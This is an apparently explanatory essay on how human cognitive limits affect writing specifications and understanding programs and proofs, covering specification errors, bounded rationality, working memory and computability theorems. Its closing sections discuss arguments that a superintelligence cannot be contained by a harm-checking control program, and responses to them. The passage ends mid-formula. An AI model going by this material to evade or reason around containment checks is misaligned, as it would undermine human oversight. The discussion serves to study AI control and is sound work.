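# Human cognitive limits on specifying goals and understanding complex formal systems

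## What does it mean to say that human intelligence limits what we can specify or understand?

People direct much of what they build by stating goals, and they depend on systems, such as large programs and long mathematical proofs, that few or none of them fully understand. Psychologists, logicians, software engineers and philosophers have asked whether the limits of the human mind restrict how exactly people can state what they want and how well they can understand a complex formal or technical system. Much of the vocabulary for discussing these questions comes from software engineering. A computer executes only the program it has, so a gap in the instructions that a human colleague would fill with common sense becomes a fault in the result.

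A *specification* states what a system must do or achieve, not how it does it. For example, "the lift must never move with its doors open" is a specification, and the wiring of the lift's controller is one way of meeting it. A *formal specification* is written in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that software can analyse it. *Specifications for a Sorting Program*, a University of Texas teaching text, argues that writing one is worth the effort because the writer has to become clear about what the program should do, and an automated system may then be able to check whether the program does it. Ordinary prose can fall short of this precision even for small programs. Gerhart (1976) reports in *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* that she and a colleague tried to describe in English a program that breaks a text into lines of limited length, and concluded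 that nobody could state the whole problem in English without either some ambiguity or excessive length.

### Writing, validating and verifying

Turning what people want into a working system involves three separate jobs. People have to write a specification, judge whether it matches what is wanted (*validation*), and show that the system meets it (*verification*). In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference between validation and verification as two questions, which *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the right product?" for validation, and "am I building the product right?" for verification. NASA's systems engineering handbook makes the same distinction. Its engineers verify a product by showing, through test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, that it complies with each "shall" statement in the requirements. They validate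 it by showing that it serves its purpose in the environment where people will use it. NASA applies both terms to products, but people also have good reason to validate a specification before anyone builds anything, because verification takes the specification as its standard.

Machines can help far more with verification than with validation. Verification compares two written objects, a program and a specification, and when both are formal, the comparison is mathematical. A *proof assistant* is software for doing this kind of mathematics. A person states definitions and a theorem, such as that a program always meets its specification, and supplies a proof, often with the software filling in routine steps. The software checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. An accepted proof guarantees the theorem exactly as the person wrote it, provided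 that the trusted computing base (everything the guarantee relies on without proof) is correct.

Validation compares something written with an idea in somebody's head. Gerhart and her co-author Lawrence Yelowitz held that this step must remain informal. A second formal text would not help by itself, because someone would still have to judge whether it matched the idea.

### A specification for sorting

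Sorting a list of numbers is one of the simplest programming tasks, but it is still easy to specify wrongly. In Pucella's (2009) university lecture notes, *Interfaces and Specifications*, a customer, Alice, wants a sorting function from a supplier, Bob. If Alice asks only for a function that takes a list of integers and returns a list of integers, Bob can return the list unchanged. If she adds that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before, Bob can return only the first number, because a list with one member is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would also meet the specification.

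Alice might then require the output to have the same set of elements as the input. That rules out the empty list, but a set ignores repetition, so a program that turns [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] still passes. She needs the output to be a *permutation* of the input, with the same items each appearing the same number of times. Pucella defines the term by a procedure that takes the first item of one list, finds it in the other list, removes one copy of it there, and moves on to the next item. The lists are permutations of each other if every item in the first has a match and nothing is left over in the second.

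| Condition on the output | Outputs that count as correct for [2, 2, 1] |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | [ ], [1], [0, 0, 0], [1, 2, 2] and endlessly many others |
| Ascending order, same set of elements | [1, 2], [1, 1, 2], [1, 2, 2] and endlessly many others |
| Ascending order, permutation of the input | [1, 2, 2] only |

For a list of plain numbers, the last version allows only one output, the correct one. But someone had to think of particular cases to find the gaps. The phrase "ascending order" doesn't draw attention to the empty list, and "the same set of elements" looks complete until somebody tries a list with a repeated number.

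Experts have missed the same cases. Gerhart and Yelowitz collected mistakes from published work on rigorous programming, much of it used for teaching, and found that proofs of sorting programs often left out the condition that the output be a permutation of the input. Without it, a program that overwrites every entry with zero counts as a correct sort. Specifications for searching a table similarly allowed a program to write the wanted item into the table and report finding it there. Gerhart included a mistake from her own thesis, in which she had proved correct a program for generating magic squares, grids of the numbers 1 to N² whose rows, columns and main diagonals all have the same sum. Her specification didn't require the grid to contain those numbers, so a grid of zeros satisfies it. She had become so absorbed in the difficult proof that she forgot to finish stating what she was proving.

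The collection gives no error rate, because Gerhart and Yelowitz came across the mistakes in their normal reading and did not count the sound specifications. They also grant that some writers deliberately set permutation aside to prove it by other means. The cases do show that a bad specification can go unnoticed even when the proof is correct. One paper demonstrated the power of an automatic verifier on a program that was meant to set a flag to 0 if a number is prime and to 1 if it is not. The formal specification had two conditions, one for what must hold if the flag is 0 and one for what must hold if the flag is 1. A program that sets the flag to 2 meets both, since neither "if" applies. Gerhart and Yelowitz point out that the proof never needed the assumption about the input, which a person working by hand would probably have noticed but which could go unremarked in a machine proof.

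They recommend the "absurd program test", which involves looking for the shortest program that satisfies the specification, without starting from the intended solution, and checking whether that program is obviously wrong. The test would have caught the zeros. It still depends on somebody's imagination, and sometimes the gap is in the definition of a word the specification uses. Programmers who reason about permutations commonly use three facts: every list is a permutation of itself, swapping two items gives a permutation, and a permutation of a permutation is a permutation. All three are also true of the relation "has the same sum as", so anyone who took them for a definition would have to accept [2, 2] as the sorted form of [1, 3].

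Even the correct definition of sorting does not settle what people want. If a phone book has two entries under one name, either order meets the specification. A user who wants such entries to keep their original order needs a stable sort. The University of Washington teaching slide *Another classic mis-specification* notes that this is more complicated to specify. Validation has to establish whether the user cares about that order, because a proof assistant cannot.

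### Predicting, explaining and changing

Understanding a system can mean being able to predict what it will do, explain why it does it, or change it safely. People often have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a passenger can predict what a lift will do well enough to use it every day without knowing how its controller works.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes the opposite case, in which people can explain how a system works but can't predict what it will do. The mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed checkers programs that used past games to adjust the weights they gave to features of a position. The programmers knew how the adjustment worked because they had designed it. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, however, such a program could use tactics that nobody had foreseen to beat the person who had written it.

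Changing a system safely requires a further kind of understanding, which the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur called a "theory" of the program. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that this theory, held in the programmers' heads, is the main product of programming and that the program text is secondary. Programmers who have the theory can say which part of the world each part of the program deals with, justify why each part is as it is, and see how a new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur thought this resemblance could not be reduced to rules, much as nobody can write down criteria for recognising a face.

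Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group set out to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group had the full annotated text, extensive written design discussion and the first group's advice. Yet in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the design and would have destroyed its simplicity. The first group spotted these cases at once and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Later programmers worked on the compiler without that advice, and after about ten years the structure was still visible but no longer effective. Naur drew such cases from his own experience or from people directly involved, and he limited his conclusion to certain kinds of large programs. Within those limits the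 case is persuasive, because the second group missed things that were in the documents it had. Naur calls a program "dead" once its team has dispersed, though it may keep producing useful results without anyone understanding it. The loss shows only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently.

### Limits that resources can move, and limits that they cannot

When we say that people cannot understand something, we may mean either of two kinds of limit. A *resource limit* is one that more time, memory, tools or people would move. For example, few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but almost anyone who has learned long multiplication can do it on paper. A *limit in principle* would remain however much of these we had. Nobody will ever write the square root of two as a fraction of whole numbers, because mathematicians have proved that no such fraction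 exists. The gaps in the sorting specification reflect resource limits, since they closed as soon as somebody considered the right case. Most of what psychologists and economists study as bounded rationality, meaning decision-making by agents with limited information, time and computing capacity, also concerns resource limits.

The sentence also leaves unclear whether "people" means individuals or groups. A group with reviewers, notation and computers may manage what one person cannot, and in Naur's compiler story the knowledge belonged to a team. But extra people do not always help. Authors, reviewers and readers had all missed the errors that Gerhart and Yelowitz collected. When Gerhart and Yelowitz wrote to one author to ask whether his formal statement about reversing a list matched the informal one, the correspondence did not settle the question.

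In an early and careful statement of the worry, Wiener allowed that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But understanding it might take longer than the machine's operation, or longer than any given number of years or generations, and criticism that arrives too late is useless. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. On this view, when there is a deadline, limited resources can prevent understanding as effectively as a limit in principle.

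Wiener's warning about goals follows from the same point about speed. If people cannot intervene once a machine has started, he warns, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". But if the process is slow enough to watch and correct, people can tolerate a poor specification for a while and fix it as they see the results.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered the limits of understanding in *The Humble Programmer* (1972). Computers had become more than a thousand times more powerful, society's ambitions had grown in proportion, and programmers could not keep up. Dijkstra observed that two programs for the same task can differ enormously in how easily a person can reason about them, and proposed that programmers write only the manageable kind. A competent programmer, he wrote, knows "the strictly limited size of his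 own skull" and avoids clever tricks. He did not conclude that large systems are beyond understanding, because abstraction lets a short piece of reasoning cover a vast number of cases, and he had looked for a fundamental reason why it should fail as programs grow and found none. He suspected that the effort of understanding a well-made program need grow only in proportion to its length, though he called this an assumption that experience had not yet disproved. He did not expect better tools to make programming easy, since people would then attempt problems that had previously been beyond them.

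Dijkstra also thought it possible that programmers would be producing virtually bug-free systems before the end of the 1970s, by constructing each program together with a proof of its correctness. Hoare (1996) surveyed industry practice and found that engineers were instead getting reliable software mostly through inspection, targeted testing, fixing errors in products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering. Formal proof played only a small direct part.

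This raises two independent questions. The first is whether, even with tools and cooperation, there is a limit to how precisely people can state their goals and how well they can understand complex systems. The second is whether it matters in practice when people do fall short.

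## How much can one person hold in mind and reason through?

Classical economics assumed a decision-maker with enough memory and computing power for any decision. The American social scientist Herbert Simon spelled out what such a person would have to do in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He must know every action open to him, every outcome each action might have, how likely each outcome is, and how much he values it compared with any other. He then weights each outcome's value by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total. Because he has listed every consequence in advance, he would not forget the empty list when specifying a sorting program.

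Simon found no evidence that people make these calculations in choices of any complexity. In one of his examples, a man selling a house must accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next. His best policy is to accept only an offer that beats what he can expect from waiting. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, that every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and that he must sell on the last day. He can expect $15,000 on that day, so on the day before he should refuse anything lower. Following that policy over the last two days brings him $16,250 on average, so he should refuse anything below that on the day before those. He can work back to today in the same way. The arithmetic is simple, but he needs to know the probability of every offer on every future day, and few sellers do. Simon's more realistic seller sets a high price, watches the offers that come in, and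 adjusts the price until he gets an offer he accepts.

### Good enough

In a second paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon called this way of choosing *satisficing*. A satisficer takes the first option that is good enough. The standard rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are not. Satisficers also don't have to put everything they value on one scale. Someone choosing a job can set a minimum for salary, another for climate and another for prestige, and take the first job that meets all three. A specification likewise separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones without ranking them.

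This can greatly reduce the effort required. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. When he looked only for a line that led to a clearly won position and then checked the opponent's replies, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each of two positions. This was a rough trial, and he did not report how often the method finds the best move.

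Whether a good-enough choice is adequate depends on the environment. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. Simon's 1956 paper describes an animal that wanders at random until it sees food and then walks to it. If one place in 10,000 holds food, each move brings 1,000 new places into view, and the animal can make 100 moves before it starves, its chance of seeing no food in that time is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The animal doesn't need to plan or rank outcomes. But if food is a hundred times rarer, the same animal starves about nine times in ten. By the same reasoning, a casual search will find common faults in a specification but will probably miss a fault that depends on a rare combination of events.

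### Counting the cost of thinking

Simon's account left open how much effort a decision deserves. The term *bounded rationality* now covers a wide range of theories (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*), which answer this question differently. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman started a tradition of cataloguing *biases* (systematic departures from logic, probability theory or consistent choice) and explaining them by mental shortcuts. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, object that researchers have proposed so many shortcuts that it is often hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation.

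Their alternative is to work out the best strategy for a mind with given abilities. From the strategies that the mind can carry out, resource-rational analysis selects the one with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking.

Reasoning takes time and attention that the person could have spent on something else. Suppose that a reviewer can skim a specification, which takes 1 unit of effort and gives an 80 per cent chance of catching a certain fault, or read it line by line, which takes 6 units and gives a 95 per cent chance. If catching the fault is worth 10 units, skimming is better, with a net value of 7 against 3.5. If it is worth 100, careful reading is better, with a net value of 89 against 79. The two methods are equally good when the fault is worth about 33. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have mostly solved this problem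 already and left people with simple rules that work well. They do not suppose that people do the calculation in their heads.

A list of biases can record that people skim, but the equation also predicts when they should stop skimming, as the stakes rise or thinking gets easier, and which information they should ignore. Lieder and Griffiths cite a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix in which a person attends to the few variables that vary most and matter most, and fills in default values for the rest. Gabaix and his colleagues found that it predicted people's choices better than expected utility theory did. Another model, in which attention is scarce even when information is readily available, accounts for the puzzling finding that adding a new option makes people more likely to choose one of the old ones.

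The same method can also show that people think too much. Researchers who worked out the ideal moment to stop gathering evidence in simple visual judgments, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, found that people wait too long. This counts against the idea that people always use their resources well, and Lieder and Griffiths accept that it is too early to know how close to the ideal people come. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, complains that they sometimes go from recommending a method to claiming that people are resource-rational. The complaint is fair, because researchers using the method are supposed to revise their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes when a prediction fails. Unless somebody measures that time and effort independently, a researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

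Nobody can check all of their own beliefs for consistency, and philosophers disagree about what such limits imply for how people ought to think. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some epistemologists conclude that people should not be held to complete consistency. Even so, an inconsistent specification is useless because no system can meet it.

### How much fits in mind at once

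Psychologists have tried to measure the capacity that these theories take as given. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed two kinds of experiment. In one, listeners heard a tone and had to say which of a known set it was. They made few mistakes with up to four tones and many with larger sets. Each answer carried about 2.5 bits of information, however large the set. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives, so 2.5 bits is enough to tell about six tones apart.

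The other kind of experiment measured how long a list people could repeat after hearing it once. This length hardly depended on how many bits each item carried. People could repeat about nine binary digits (9 bits) or about five short English words (roughly 50 bits). Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a limited number of *chunks*, groups of items remembered as one unit, and that people can fit more into each chunk by recoding. For example, someone who has learned to read 101 as "five" has to remember one item instead of three. Miller suspected that the number seven appeared in both kinds of experiment only by coincidence.

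Seven also turned out to be too high, because people silently repeat a list and group its items as they go, which lengthens the list they can recall. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that limited these habits and estimated the capacity at about four chunks. His later article *The Magical Mystery Four* describes a central store of three to five meaningful items in young adults. Zhijian Chen and Cowan taught people pairs of words until each pair had become a single chunk, then tested them on lists of pairs and lists of single words. When participants had to keep saying "the", which prevented silent rehearsal, they remembered about three units, whether pairs or single words.

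Researchers still dispute whether working memory has a fixed number of slots. Schurgin, Wixted and Brady (2020) explained people's errors in visual memory by the strength of each memory, without assuming a fixed number. The figure of four is safest as a summary of how people perform in certain tasks. People also differ in working-memory capacity, and Mashburn, Tsukahara and Engle report that it strongly predicts the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This correlation does not show that storage space causes the difference, and many theories give the central role to control of attention.

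To reason, people must relate items as well as store them. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) measures the difficulty of a thought by how many things can vary in the relation it involves. "Ann is taller than Bill" relates two things, a + b = c relates three, and the proportion a/b = c/d relates four. The paper puts the usual adult limit at around one relation among four things at a time.

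Graeme Halford and three other researchers tested the limit with statistical interactions in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when a drug lowers blood pressure more in men than in women. If that difference between the sexes is larger in old people than in young people, three variables interact. The participants were academics who looked at graphs of interactions among two to five made-up variables and completed sentences describing them. Halford's team chose this task because every variable affects the answer, so people cannot easily split the problem into parts. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three variables to four. With five, the participants did no better than chance.

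The participants had the graphs in front of them, so forgetting the data cannot be the whole explanation. But a graph of five variables is crowded, and some of the difficulty may have been in finding the right bars. Still, the result fits the memory research well enough that *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (Halford, Cowan and Andrews, 2007) proposes that memory and reasoning have related limits. In a University of Queensland press release (2005), Halford's team warned that a worker who faces too many variables may resort to a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure or in unusual circumstances.

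### Does a small capacity mean a small understanding?

Even if people can relate only about four things at once, they may still be able to understand something with more than four interacting parts, because each of the four things can be large. The best-known evidence comes from chess experiments by Chase and Simon (1973), in which players saw a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, a good club player about eight and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that the master could hold no more items in mind than the others, but saw familiar groups of pieces where the beginner saw single pieces.

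That experiment had only three players. Fernand Gobet and Simon (1996) pooled many later studies and found that stronger players do remember random positions slightly better, which they attributed to familiar patterns that arise by chance. The main point still holds, and Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) also found support for it in a study of one student. Over about 20 months of practice, he increased the number of digits he could repeat from seven to nearly 80, largely by treating groups of digits as running times. His limit for letters stayed at about six, so practice had given him bigger chunks of digits without increasing his memory capacity in general.

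On this view, experts draw on a huge stock of patterns in long-term memory, which has no comparable limit. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, treats this memory as part of the environment in which thought takes place, like a reference book the thinker carries in his head.

Halford, Wilson and Phillips point out that a person can't reason about the relations between the parts of a chunk without unpacking it. Speed, for example, is distance divided by time. A person who thinks of speed as a single quantity has room to relate it to other things, but has to unpack it to see what happens when the distance doubles and the time halves. The word "permutation" is a similar chunk for a programmer reasoning about sorting. It saves effort as long as the programmer has the right definition in mind. A programmer who never unpacks it may not notice that he is relying on a looser definition,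 such as "has the same sum as".

Writing and notation extend people's reach in a different way, by letting them work through a large problem in small steps. This works even for the five-variable problems. If each variable has two values, the graph shows 32 averages. A person with a pencil can subtract them in pairs, then subtract the differences in pairs, and so on, finding the size of the interaction after 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. For this problem, then, the limit that Halford's team measured is a resource limit. But the calculation does not show the person how the five variables work together, and it helps only someone who already knows which five variables to examine.

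People writing specifications often don't know which features will interact. A system with ten features has 45 pairs of features and 210 groups of four, and a fault may appear only when one particular group is active. A team can list all 210 groups and divide them among its members. But if each member looks after one feature and nobody checks the combinations, finding the fault is nobody's job. Division of labour helps most when the parts of a system affect one another only weakly, a property Simon called near-decomposability. When many parts interact strongly, somebody still has to consider them together, either in their own head or through a procedure the team trusts.

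### Misjudging one's own understanding

These aids also depend on people noticing when they need them. Participants in Halford's experiment did notice, since the University of Queensland reports that their confidence fell along with their performance as the problems got harder. People are less likely to notice the gaps in their understanding of everyday objects. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a question that required understanding the mechanism, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

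Ratings fell much less, or not at all, when people had to tell the plot of a film or describe how to do something, such as baking biscuits. This suggests that the fall wasn't only because writing an explanation makes people modest. The illusion was also stronger for devices with more of their parts visible. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they could work out with the object in front of them for what they already know. Their tests used household devices, so they don't show how large the error is for a program or a formula. Other experiments have tested how far people overrate their reading of formal notation.

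Working in groups can make the error worse. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) told people about invented natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, even though they had not seen the explanation. The effect disappeared when the scientists were keeping the explanation secret. A reviewer who knows that a colleague understands part of a design may likewise feel that he understands it.

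Asking people for an explanation is an easy way to expose how much they overestimate their understanding. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated earlier experiments in which people had to explain how political policies work, participants again rated their understanding lower afterwards. In the original experiments, people also moved to more moderate positions once they saw how little they could explain. Crawford and Ruscio found no such change, so people can admit that they understand a policy less well than they thought and still support it just as strongly.

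## Are some systems beyond any finite mind, or beyond the human one?

Many of the limits psychologists have measured are resource limits. Logicians and computer scientists have also proved theorems that set limits in principle. Some writers have applied these theorems to artificial intelligence and concluded that people could never fully check or control a powerful enough system. The theorems have exact conditions, though, and they restrict anything that reasons by fixed rules, not human beings in particular.

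### Judging every possible program

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any proposed checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and does the opposite of what it predicts. The program loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will loop. The checker is wrong about this program, so it does not solve the halting problem.

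*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends this to much of what people want to know about programs. It says that if a property concerns what a program computes rather than how its text is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. For example, software can tell whether a program's text contains a certain command, but no software can tell, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly.

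A perfect checker for sorting programs cannot exist, because it could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether program A stops on a certain input, one could write a new program that first runs A on that input and then sorts whatever list the user supplies. The new program sorts correctly if A stops, and never starts sorting if A runs forever. Applying the checker to the text of the new program would therefore show whether A stops.

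Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but any particular program may still be easy to check. Engineers can prove that a particular sorting program is correct, reject programs that come without a proof, or use a restricted programming language that makes checking easier. The theorem also doesn't apply to a checker that may answer "don't know". It limits people as well as machines if the way people judge programs amounts to an algorithm, and nobody has shown that human judges can do better.

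### Proving that something is complicated

Some objects are hard to understand because they have no short description. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a line or two of code prints them. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to two million bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a much shorter program to print it.

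A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can apply. Gregory Chaitin proved that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L. *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity* (Chaitin, 1974) presents this result as a version of Gödel's theorem on the limitations of the axiomatic method.

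The proof uses a program that goes through the system's proofs one by one until it finds a proof that some string has complexity above L, then prints that string. Suppose the program takes 5,000 bits, apart from the number L, and L is 10,000. Writing L into the program adds fewer than 30 bits. If the system contained such a proof, a program of about 5,030 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than 10,000. The system could verify that the program prints the string, so it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore has no such proof.

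Complex strings are common. According to nLab, a mathematics wiki, only finitely many strings have a complexity of L or less, and the system may even be able to prove that all the others exceed L. But it cannot prove this of any particular string. There are fewer than 2^10,001 programs of up to 10,000 bits, but 2^20,000 strings of 20,000 bits. Someone who tosses a coin 20,000 times can therefore be almost certain that the record has a complexity above 10,000, although the system cannot prove it. Similarly, people who find no short description of a very complicated object may have good reason to think that none exists, but beyond a certain size they cannot expect a proof. A stronger set of axioms may have a higher L, but it will still have one, whether a person or a machine does the reasoning.

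### Predictors that nobody can prove powerful

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses the same style of argument to study prediction. A *predictor* is a program that reads the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows predictors unlimited computing time, memory and data.

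Even so, no predictor learns every sequence that a computer can generate. For any predictor, someone can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each digit it predicts. The predictor is then wrong at every step, yet the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the program is the predictor plus a few lines. So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. Such predictors exist for every n, and they need not be much more complex than n.

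Legg then proved that every formal system has a bound on n above which it cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Infinitely many statements of this form are true, but the system cannot prove one above the bound because a short program could then search for the proof and print the predictor, and no short program can print a predictor that powerful. (Legg states the theorem for consistent systems, but the argument also needs the system to prove no false statements of this kind.) He estimates that the bound is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and computer. He concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

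Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that begins with a million random digits and continues with 0s forever. Legg also describes one fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose nth digit, for all large enough n, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. It runs all programs of up to n bits for a limited time and follows one whose output matches the digits so far.

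In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard takes this to mean that the difficulty lies entirely with sequences that require an extreme amount of computation. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history, which is less than 2ⁿ when n is above 400. On this estimate, Legg's simple predictor could learn any sequence that anything in the universe could generate, but it would need far too much computing time to run in the universe. For sequences that could actually arise, the obstacle Hibbard describes is therefore a resource limit. Whether any predictor is both general and fast enough to use remains unknown.

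### Theorems with short statements and enormous proofs

Even when a system can prove a statement, the proof may be too long for anyone to read. Kurt Gödel's 1936 *speed-up theorem* shows that the length can depend enormously on the axioms. It compares formal systems of increasing strength, such as ordinary arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers, and second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of them. Buss explains in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that Gödel measured length by the number of steps in a proof, and that no computable function limits how much longer a proof in the weaker system may have to be. For example, some theorems have a proof of n steps in the stronger system but need more than 2^n steps in the weaker one.

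The sentence "this statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than a googolplex symbols" is true if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) If the statement had such a proof, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic could confirm this by checking the proof, which would make Peano arithmetic inconsistent. Peano arithmetic can also prove the statement by going through every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none is a proof of it, but that takes at least a googolplex symbols. Anyone who adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent can prove the statement in a few lines.

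The effect also occurs with sentences that don't refer to themselves. Harvey Friedman found a statement about finite tree diagrams whose shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has a length greater than a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below. The statement has a short proof in second-order arithmetic.

A new principle can therefore bring a proof that was far too long down to a manageable length, much as a new chunk does for material held in memory. But people have to accept the principle, and stronger principles may be harder to justify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, some truths of arithmetic are unprovable even in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics. Proving them would require methods that mathematicians would not today regard as unproblematic and conclusive. The speed-up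 theorem also doesn't guarantee that every long proof has a short substitute in a system people have reason to trust.

### Checking a superintelligence for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the halting problem to a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the brightest people. They imagine a control program that predicts whether such a machine will harm anyone and lets it act only if it won't. For any program T, they define another program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. This program does harm only if T stops, so a procedure that always predicted harm correctly would solve the halting problem. They also assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can contain it in every case.

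*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, distinguishes arbitrary programs from particular ones. No procedure settles every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, designers choose which programs to write, and they could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

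Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general-purpose language and the state of the world as its input, so present methods could not verify it. This is a reasonable worry about engineering, but the theorem does not support it. The proof does not depend on the machine's intelligence, so it applies equally to an ordinary computer with enough memory and to what Turing called "a man provided with paper, pencil, and rubber, and subject to strict discipline". Alfonseca and colleagues quote this remark to show how little it takes to run any program. CSER uses it against them, because people could run any program on paper and yet do not behave arbitrarily.

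The impossibility also depends on requiring the control program to allow everything harmless. A more cautious program could block whatever it cannot prove safe. It would block some useful actions, but it would never allow a harmful one if its definition of harm were sound and its model of the world accurate. Both conditions are very difficult to meet, and CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice.

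### Trusting a system that is never wrong

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know". A group *trusts* the system if its members assume that it is accurate. The system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. So for any accurate, trusted system, there is a problem that a person can provably solve and the system cannot.

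Suppose a system A judges whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a test program that takes two inputs, a program P and a record of A examining P. If the record is genuine and ends with A certifying that P always stops, the test program runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from P's answer. In every other case it stops at once. If A is accurate, the test program always stops, because it runs only programs that A has correctly certified. But A cannot certify the test program itself. If it did, someone could give the test program its own text and the record of that certification, and it would have to return an answer different from its own. So A must abstain, while people who trust A can prove in a few lines that the test program always stops.

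The same thing happens with time limits. For any number of steps, such as a trillion, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that people who trust A can briefly prove will not stop within that many steps. If A is accurate, it must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly that many steps itself. Similar results hold for other properties of programs, including whether a program does harm, and for systems that give probabilities accurate only to within 0.25.

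The people in this proof have one advantage over A, the assumption that A is accurate, and their proof fails if that assumption is wrong. A second machine that made the same assumption could solve the problem as easily as they do. So could an improved version of A, although it would face a new problem of its own. If a program could reproduce the way a group of people judges programs, and those people never made mistakes, they too would be unable to solve the problem for a test program built around their group.

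The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove, and that human minds therefore exceed any machine. A central objection is that this conclusion requires people to be certain that their own reasoning is sound, which they cannot be. Panigrahy and Sharan keep their result separate from this much stronger claim and do not argue that human reasoning is superior overall.

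### The cost of agreement

People may also fail to direct a system because they cannot agree, with it or with one another, about what is good. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models *alignment*, the task of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, as a conversation among N agents, both people and machines, about M objectives. Each objective scores every possible state of affairs from 0 to 1. The agents have different information and may start from different beliefs. They exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores on each objective differ by at most a small amount ε.

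Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

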